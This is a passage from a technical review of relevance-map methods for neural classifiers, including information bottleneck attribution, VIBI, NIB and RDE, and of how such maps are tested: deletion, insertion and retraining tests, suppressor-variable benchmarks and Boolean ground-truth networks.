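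The per-sample version has a side effect, which appears in the accuracy of ResNet-50 with the bottleneck in place. Without a bottleneck, the accuracy was 76.0%. In the table, $k$ is the number of units in the layer:

| β | Per-sample: divergence per unit | Per-sample: accuracy | Readout: divergence per unit | Readout: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1/k$ | 0.248 | 100% | 0.222 | 73.5% |
| $10/k$ | 0.098 | 98.4% | 0.079 | 66.0% |
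| $100/k$ | 0.019 | 42.7% | 0.023 | 30.2% |

With the middle setting, the per-sample mask corrects most of the network's mistakes, because the loss uses the correct class and the optimisation removes evidence against it. For a misclassified photograph, the map therefore shows evidence that *could* have led to the right answer, not the reasons for the wrong one. To find those reasons, one can use the predicted class in the loss instead. RDE avoids this problem because it penalises any departure from the original score.

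### The 2020 results

Schulz and colleagues compared both versions with ten baselines on ResNet-50 and VGG-16. In the degradation test, they replaced tiles of the image in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measured the area between the two score curves. In a second test, they checked what share of the highest-scoring pixels fell inside a box that people had drawn around the object, using 11,849 photographs in which the box covered less than a third of the image. Higher is better in both tests:

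| | Degradation, ResNet-50 | Degradation, VGG-16 | Box, ResNet-50 | Box, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-sample, β = $10/k$ | 0.571 | 0.585 | 0.620 | 0.593 |
| Readout, β = $10/k$ | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.484 | 0.437 |
| Best earlier method | 0.577 | 0.576 | 0.468 | 0.441 |

The degradation results are for tiles of 14 by 14 pixels. The small differences between methods are weak evidence, because Schulz and colleagues tuned their own settings on the degradation test but used the published settings for the other methods. Their lead in the box test is much larger, but that test would give a correct map a bad score if the classifier relied on the background, which it may do. Schulz and colleagues recommend the per-sample version, which did better in both tests and needs only the means and variances of the activations.

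They also randomised the network's weights, layer by layer, to see whether the maps would change. The per-sample maps changed clearly once the last layer was random, whereas those from guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation stayed similar even when much of the network was random. These results set the standard for image classifiers in 2020, but both networks are now old.

### VIBI and the choice of input features

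A year before IBA, Bang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining A Black-box By Using A Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach*, had applied the bottleneck to the input itself. Their method, VIBI, selects $k$ chunks of the input, such as words or small squares of pixels. Like L2X, it trains a selector and a predictor together, which Bang and colleagues call the explainer and the approximator. If $T$ stands for what the approximator receives, the objective is

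$$\max\; I(T;Y)-\beta\,I(X;T).$$

The first term is the quantity L2X maximises, and VIBI also uses L2X's smooth way of drawing $k$ chunks. Bang and colleagues motivate the second term with film reviews. The explanations "great, great" and "great, thought provoking" are about equally short, but the first is redundant and the second is more useful.

The penalty they actually train with cannot make this distinction. They bound $I(X;T)$ by a constant plus

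$$\mathbb E_X\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(z\mid X)\,\|\,r(z))\bigr],$$

where $z$ records which chunks the explainer selects and $r$ is a fixed reference distribution over selections. This divergence depends on the selection probabilities and not on the words in the selected positions, so picking "great" twice costs no more than picking two different words with the same probabilities. *Explanation-based Counterfactual Retraining(XCR)* (2022) describes the penalty more accurately as a term that raises the entropy of the selection, and as the only difference between VIBI and L2X.

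Although Bang and colleagues don't present it this way, the penalty is also an upper bound on the information that the *choice* of chunks carries about the input, so a strong penalty would suppress label leakage. But VIBI uses β = 0.01, so a choice that carries one nat about the input can add as little as 0.01 nats to the objective, far less than the explainer can gain by encoding the label in that choice. *TimeX++* (2024), a method for explaining decisions about time series, describes the same problem in bottleneck explanations generally, since a selection that merely signals the label can score well on both terms of the objective.

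Bang and colleagues used VIBI to explain a film-review classifier that was 87% accurate, selecting five words per review. The classifier had labelled one negative review of a gangster film as positive, and the words selected from that review included "enjoyable" and "exciting". For a classifier of handwritten digits, VIBI selected four squares of 4 by 4 pixels per image.

### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, split the input into words or image patches and pass information between them through a mechanism called attention. *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (2020) was the first to use IBA to explain transformers' decisions about text, and reports better results than integrated gradients and LIME on four datasets.

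Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, objects to adding noise after training because the network was not trained with that noise. Murphy therefore builds the bottlenecks into an image transformer from the start. Each of the network's 36 attention heads, the units that pass information between patches, sends its message through its own noisy channel. The training loss includes β times the total divergence of these messages from a standard Gaussian.

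Varying β produces a range of networks. On 100 classes of ImageNet, a network with no communication between patches reaches 69.2% accuracy, and an ordinary one reaches 78.2%. Allowing about one nat of communication for every ten patches adds 1 to 2 percentage points, and one nat per patch adds roughly another 2. Without communication, the patches of a single image often vote for more than 50 different classes, but they agree more as communication increases.

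These nats measure messages between patches, so they do not directly give a relevance map for the pixels. *Interpretability with full complexity by constraining feature information* (2022) had earlier placed a bottleneck on each *input* feature during training, which shows how much information a model needs from each column of a table. In both cases the measurement fits the model better than IBA's does, because the noise is part of the model. However, neither can explain a network that someone else has already trained.

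### Image-text models

CLIP, a widely used image-text model, turns a picture and a caption into two lists of numbers and measures how well they match. It uses no class label, so IBA's classification loss doesn't apply. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (2023) presents M2IB, which explains a picture by using the caption as the target, so the mask has to keep whatever matches the caption, and vice versa.

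Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, criticise this approach because the random noise makes the map differ from run to run and the choice of β can change it considerably. They add that a divergence is never negative, so the map can't mark evidence against a match. In their example, M2IB highlights a cat's face when the caption is about a dog.

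Their alternative, NIB, replaces the mask with a single number λ between 0 and 1 that scales all activations at once:

$$\tilde z=\lambda z+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

They then let the noise variance σ² go to zero, which removes the randomness. They report that NIB improves on earlier methods by 9% on average for images and 58.83% for text, and runs 63.95% faster.

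*Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), a survey of information theory for models that combine several kinds of data, says that NIB's total feature importance provably equals the mutual information lost. I don't think we can read this total as a number of bits. Zhu and colleagues' bound on the information is proportional to $\lambda^2\|z\|^2/\sigma^2$, which becomes infinite for every positive λ as the noise disappears. Without noise, halving all the activations loses no information, since doubling them restores the originals. NIB seems closer to integrated gradients, which also follows the output along a path from a reference point to the full input. The reported gains may well be real, but they are not evidence that the total measures bits.

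### Video

*Extending Information Bottleneck Attribution to Video Sequences* (Solopova, Schmidt and Kolossa, 2025) applies IBA to the detection of deepfakes, videos in which software has altered a person's face. Solopova and colleagues use it to explain the decisions of two detectors, Xception, which examines single frames, and VGG11, which examines the motion between frames. They added the noise at the layer whose maps looked clearest, which favours readable maps but not necessarily faithful ones. Like Schulz and colleagues, they preferred the per-sample version, because the readout maps were less clear and consistent.

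Adding the bottleneck barely reduced accuracy, which fell from 81.51% to 81.47% for Xception and from 79.96% to 79.87% for VGG11. Eight people marked the most suspicious regions in 27 deepfakes. The region most of them chose appeared in the explanation for 63% of the videos with Xception and 41% with VGG11.

The evidence that the maps are stable over time is mixed. Solopova and colleagues report a "temporal consistency score" of 0.43 for Xception on deepfakes and 0.86 for VGG11, but their formula computes the average share of the frame that the map highlights. If they used it as written, Xception's maps cover 43% of the frame on average and VGG11's cover 86%. Two unrelated maps the size of VGG11's would share about 76% of their combined area, which is also the reported overlap between its consecutive maps. Two unrelated maps the size of Xception's would share about 27%, but the reported overlap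 is 82%, so Xception's maps do seem stable.

### Training classifiers to keep their evidence local

A classifier may use evidence from all over the image, in which case a correct map will be diffuse. Shu (2025), in *Spatial Information Bottleneck for Interpretable Image Classification*, changes the classifier instead of the map. At every training step, the method (S-IB) computes how each pixel affects the concentration of the class probabilities $p(x)$:

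$$\nabla_x\,\tfrac12\|p(x)\|^2 .$$

The squared length $\|p(x)\|^2$ is large when one class has nearly all the probability. S-IB marks the areas with the strongest response as foreground. One extra term in the loss penalises variation in the response over the background. Another rewards similar foreground responses in images with similar foregrounds. Training needs only class labels, and the extra terms don't change how the trained classifier runs.

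Shu tested S-IB on five datasets with four kinds of network. Accuracy was higher in all 20 comparisons, by 0.30 to 2.52 percentage points, though some settings were run only once, so it is unclear how much of their gain was chance. On ResNet-50, the maps from all six explanation methods tested matched boxes around the objects better on average. Average scores on tests that reveal the highest-ranked pixels first also improved for all twelve combinations of network and fine-grained dataset, such as bird species and dog breeds.

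Tests that *remove* the highest-ranked pixels gave mixed results. On a dataset of pet breeds with ResNet-50, the results got worse for every kind of map, so better agreement with the boxes did not always mean that the marked pixels mattered more to the classifier. Training also needs about 2.4 times as much time and twice as much memory. Shu states that S-IB does not estimate the mutual information terms of the original bottleneck, so its maps have no values in bits.

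## How to test whether a relevance map is good

Two tests can disagree about the same maps, as Shu's results on pet photographs showed. Each test is based on its own definition of a good map.

### The ordering test measures what RDE minimises

The relevance-ordering test restores features in order of relevance and records the distortion. It is circular as evidence for RDE, because Macdonald and colleagues define the rate-distortion function, look for masks that do well on it, and then use the same function to compare their masks with those of other methods. The overlap is even closer for the Ord-RDE of Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta (2022), whose objective is essentially the area under the test's curve. Outperforming other methods on this test shows that the optimisation worked, but not that low distortion is the right meaning of "relevant".

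The test leaves out whatever the definition leaves out. For $(x_1\wedge x_2)\vee\neg x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$, RDE gives $x_3$ zero relevance, as it would a feature that the function ignores. If we add such a feature as $x_4$, the orders 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 2, 4, 3 give the same curve, so the test can't distinguish $x_3$ from $x_4$ either.

Defenders of the test can reply that every test relies on some definition of relevance, and that it is better to state the definition. If people judge maps by eye, a map that marks the monkey will look right even when the classifier relies on the leaves. A written objective gives all methods the same target, and anyone who prefers another objective can write it down and repeat the comparison. The overlap between the test and RDE's objective also doesn't guarantee that RDE scores best, since other methods had lower distortion at some higher rates on the STL-10 photographs.

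This reply is convincing as far as it goes, but the objective includes the reference distribution, and changing that can reverse the ranking. Let the score be $0.6x_1+0.4x_2$ and the input $(1,1)$. Map A ranks $x_1$ first and map B ranks $x_2$ first, so their curves differ only where one feature is restored:

| Replacement values | Distortion, map A | Distortion, map B |
|---|---|---|
| always 0 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
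| fair coin flips | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 1 with probability 0.9 for $x_1$ and 0.1 for $x_2$ | 0.072 | 0.018 |

In the last row, a random draw nearly always gets $x_1$ right anyway, so restoring $x_2$ is more useful. Neither map is wrong. Sarpong and Commey report that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. They also cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once. They recommend publishing the assumptions with the map. For the ordering test, repeating the comparison with a second reference distribution also helps, since a ranking that holds under both is much stronger evidence.

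### Insertion, deletion and retraining

The ordering test is an insertion test: it starts from a random input and puts features back. A deletion test starts from the full input and removes features, usually the most relevant first. If the map is good, the score should fall quickly. Some researchers remove the *least* relevant features first and check that the score stays up. This produces the same masked inputs as the insertion test, in reverse order, so it adds nothing new if the replacement values are the same. Removing the most relevant features first produces different inputs and tests whether those features were needed, whereas insertion tests whether they are enough.

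The difference matters when the evidence is redundant. Suppose a classifier computes $x_1\vee x_2$ and ignores $x_3$, the input is $(1,1,1)$, and removed features become 0. The table shows the output after zero, one, two and three steps:

| Ranking | Insertion | Deletion, most relevant first |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |

Insertion tests score the two rankings the same, while deletion tests favour the one that puts both redundant features at the top. RDE looks for a small sufficient set of features and may leave out the second redundant feature, so its masks can score poorly in a deletion test without being wrong. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) raise this problem and remove the least relevant features first in their tests.

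In both kinds of test, the score may also collapse merely because a half-erased photograph looks unlike the training data. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) to deal with this. ROAR erases the highest-ranked pixels from every image, trains a new network on the erased images, and measures how much accuracy falls. Erased images then no longer look unlike the data the network was trained on.

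However, ROAR measures whether the remaining pixels still contain information about the label, not whether the original classifier used the erased ones. Suppose the classifier recognises monkeys by their faces, and most of the monkey photographs also show leaves. A correct map marks the faces. After ROAR erases them, the new network can learn to use the leaves and still be accurate, so the correct map scores poorly.

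The shape of the erased area can also distort the result. If a map outlines every monkey precisely, erasing the marked pixels leaves a monkey-shaped hole that the new network can recognise, so accuracy stays high and the map scores badly because it was precise. Keeping only the marked pixels has the opposite problem, because a map can score perfectly by encoding the class in the pixels' positions, as jointly trained selectors do.

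Schwenke and Atzmueller cite image experiments in which the shapes of masks carried information about the class. In their own earlier study, every method they analysed encoded some class information, in more complex ways than an outline. A useful check is to train another network on the masks without any pixel values. Its accuracy shows how well a network could do in the retraining test from mask shape alone.

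### Networks and data with known answers

We can avoid some of these problems by building a case where we already know the answer. Macdonald wrote a Boolean function with known prime implicants (minimal sufficient sets) as a neural network and checked which relevance methods highlight them. Because the network computes the function exactly, we know what it does and don't have to judge whether a map looks sensible.

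A network for $(x_1\wedge x_2)\vee\neg x_3$ illustrates how this can expose a method. With $a=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-1)$ for the AND and $b=1-x_3$ for the NOT, the output is

$$\Phi(x)=1-\max(0,\,1-a-b).$$

At $(1,1,0)$, the prime implicants are {1,2} and {3}. Both $a$ and $b$ are 1, so the last neuron receives $-1$ and outputs 0. Small changes to any feature don't change this output, so sensitivity analysis, which scores features by how fast the output changes, gives all three features a score of zero. A search for the smallest sufficient set returns {3}.

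Such a benchmark removes the doubts about sampling and replacement values, but not those about the definition, because prime implicants are the strict case of δ-relevant sets. A method that divides credit, such as Shapley values, serves a different purpose. A network written by hand to compute a formula may also behave quite differently from a trained one.

*On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (2020) describes a more realistic classifier, a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, and derives explanations guaranteed to hold for every setting of the pixels outside the explanation. For one image of a zero, fixing just three pixels guarantees that the network outputs "zero". A person would probably reject a map that marks only those three pixels, although it is provably correct. So asking people whether a map looks right can penalise a correct explanation of a strange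 classifier.

Other benchmarks use data constructed so that the relevant features are known. *Evaluating the Correctness of Explainable AI Algorithms for Classification* (2021) uses strings generated from formal grammars. SHAP scored higher than LIME throughout, by 26% on average in one comparison, and both got worse as the grammars became more complex. The classifiers also got worse, and we can't expect a correct map to mark the right characters if the classifier never learned the rule. The explainers' scores correlated with the classifier's accuracy, at 0.62 for SHAP and 0.46 for LIME.

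CLEVR-XAI is a benchmark of pictures with questions about the objects in them. It tests a relevance map against the objects that the question concerns. BIFOLD's *benchmarking neural network explanations*, a news item from a Berlin research institute, reports that layer-wise relevance propagation was among the best of eleven methods. Wojciech Samek helped to create the benchmark and to develop that method. Layer-wise relevance propagation did less well on a benchmark built around suppressor variables.

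### Suppressor variables

A model can need a feature that is independent of the label. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let $\rho$ be standard normal noise, independent of the label. One sensor measures the label plus the noise, and another measures only the noise:

$$x_1=y+\rho,\qquad x_2=\rho.$$

The model $f(x)=x_1-x_2$ cancels the noise and is always right. Without $x_2$, the best prediction uses the sign of $x_1$ and is right 84% of the time. The second sensor, $x_2$, is a suppressor variable: it is relevant to the model but carries zero bits about the label by itself.

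What RDE does with $x_2$ depends on the replacement values. Take $y=1$ and $\rho=1$, so the input is $(2,1)$ and $f(x)=1$. The distortions, calculated from the definition, are:

| Features kept | Each hidden feature drawn independently | Hidden features drawn from the data given the kept ones |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 1 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 0.036 |
| $x_2$ | 3 | 1 |
| both | 0 | 0 |

This model's output can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so the distortion can exceed 0.5. With independent replacement, the distortion falls below 1 only if the mask includes both features. With replacements drawn from the data, $x_1$ is nearly enough by itself, because when $x_1=2$ the label is almost certainly 1, and a realistic replacement for $x_2$ then has to be 1 as well. The explanation therefore leaves out the suppressor, $x_2$, although the model always subtracts it.

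*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. The normal level of a blood marker for a disease differs between the sexes, although the disease is equally common in both. A model can diagnose more accurately by subtracting the normal level for each sex. A clinician who sees "sex" marked as important may wrongly conclude that it is linked to the disease or, knowing that it isn't, that the model can't be trusted.

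They therefore propose that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically dependent on the label:

$$p(x_i,y)\neq p(x_i)\,p(y)\quad\text{for some values of } x_i \text{ and } y.$$

To test common methods against this condition, they generated 100 datasets, each with 1,000 images of 8 by 8 pixels. The class changes the brightness of two blobs, at the upper left and lower left. A random distractor, unrelated to the class, changes the upper left and upper right. A linear classifier can use the upper right to remove the distractor from the upper left, so the upper right contains suppressors. All pixels also receive correlated noise. At the strongest signal, the classifiers were almost always right.

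Wilming and colleagues measured how well each map separated the pixels that depend on the class from the rest, using the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the stronger signals, LIME and two methods that shuffle one feature at a time levelled off at around 0.6. Anchors also did badly, while SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation performed moderately. Some methods gave more relevance to the upper right of the image, which had no information about the class, than to the lower left, which had information about the class and no distractor.

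The best methods performed almost perfectly. One of them, the linear activation pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the two-sensor example, this gives 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, whereas the model's weights are 1 and −1. But in these data, dependence on the class amounts to covariance with the class, and an accurate model's output closely follows the class. The method therefore estimates the quantity that defines the right answer, which is the same circularity as with RDE and the ordering test. The best methods also produced maps for single images that looked almost the same as their maps for the whole dataset and barely resembled the particular image.

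The result shows that most of these methods can't identify which features are related to the label, but not that they misdescribe the model. If the second sensor breaks and always returns 0, the model's accuracy falls from 100% to 84%, so an engineer would want a map that marks $x_2$. Wilming and colleagues accept that features that strongly influence the output can be useful for debugging, but argue that we shouldn't analyse a model without considering the data it was trained on.

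Their condition would also fail to count either feature as important in Kohavi and John's example, even though the two together determine the label. They acknowledge that nonlinear problems need a better definition, because the information may lie only in how features depend on each other. They don't claim that their numbers hold generally, because nobody knows how common strong suppressors are in practice.

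### One decision with several smallest explanations

Even when we agree on the definition of relevance, more than one answer may be right. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if A or B is true, and both are true. Fixing A guarantees the output, and so does fixing B. A map with one number per feature can mark only one of them as relevant, which hides the other, or it can give each a half.

The blend loses information because we can't tell it from a map of "A and B". Any method that treats interchangeable features alike gives A and B equal scores in both cases. If hidden features are replaced by fair coin flips, the Shapley values are 0.125 each for "or" and 0.375 each for "and", but the two heatmaps look identical when each is scaled to its own maximum.

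*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) defines sufficient, necessary and complete reasons for a Boolean classifier's decision. A sufficient reason is a prime implicant, and the complete reason joins all the sufficient reasons with "or". For "A and (B or C)" with all three true, the sufficient reasons are {A,B} and {A,C}, and A is necessary because it belongs to both. The complete reason fully accounts for the decision, but it is a formula and doesn't fit into a heatmap, and the number of prime implicants can grow exponentially with the number of features.

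Schwenke and Atzmueller tested what existing methods do in such cases. They built 21 small datasets, most of which combine AND, OR and XOR gates through a final gate. Most also contain inputs that never affect the label, which serve as a reference level. The features are independent, and the rules determine which sets of features are sufficient for each input. For example, a true AND requires all of its inputs, while any one false input is enough for a false AND. They trained small convolutional networks and transformers, and compared 14 ways of scoring single inputs, including integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP. About 75% of the original networks reached 100% accuracy, and the main results come from these. Including retraining, the study took more than 400,000 training runs.

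Their main test measures how often a method scores an irrelevant input higher than an input that is part of a smallest explanation. Every method failed in some scenarios, and many did worse when several inputs were needed together than when any one of them was enough. The best way to process the scores also differed by method. Integrated gradients worked best with absolute values, KernelSHAP with negative scores set to zero, and Grad-CAM with its scores unchanged.

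This is strong evidence that none of these 14 methods can be trusted to identify a smallest explanation in every case, since the rules were simple and the networks had mastered them. Some of the failures may not be errors in the map, however. A network can have perfect accuracy even if an irrelevant input shifts its score slightly, for example from 0.97 to 0.95, and a map of the score could correctly mark that input. Schwenke and Atzmueller also found that random forests gave the irrelevant inputs surprisingly high importance on the smaller datasets, and could not explain why. None of the 14 methods optimises a mask, so the study is only indirect evidence about RDE.

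They recommend scores for pairs of features as well as for single ones. A simple pair score takes the probability of output 1 with both features fixed, subtracts the probability with each one fixed alone, and adds the probability with neither fixed. At the input where A and B are both true, this gives

$$\text{AND: } 1-0.5-0.5+0.25=0.25,\qquad \text{OR: } 1-1-1+0.75=-0.25.$$

The sign of the score shows whether the features are needed together or can replace each other. The drawback is that there are many scores to compute. An image with 784 pixels has 306,936 pairs, and capturing redundancy among three or more features requires scoring larger groups.

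### Whether masks help people

A map could pass all these tests and still not help anyone. To test whether it helps, one could show people a classifier's decisions, give half of them the masks as well, and ask everyone to predict the classifier's output on new inputs or find its mistakes. Wilming and colleagues note that studies with people typically measure this kind of benefit, but warn that human judgements can be highly biased.

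There is little evidence that sparse masks help people predict or correct a model, though this doesn't show that they can't. The experiments with people mostly address narrower questions. In the film review study by Chen and colleagues, readers could guess the classifier's label from ten selected words, but hardly better than from the whole review. The radiologists in the study by Jethani and colleagues judged whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis, not whether they revealed anything about the classifier. Kolek and colleagues gave convincing readings of a few misclassified photographs but didn't test those readings on new images.

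The classifier of zeros and ones is a small example of a successful prediction. Because the three pixels guarantee the answer "zero", anyone who knows them can draw a different picture around them and predict that the network will still classify it as a zero. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* shows images made this way, which the network misclassifies. This sparse explanation revealed how the model would fail, but it came with a proof that covers every setting of the other pixels. An RDE mask for an ordinary image classifier has no such proof.
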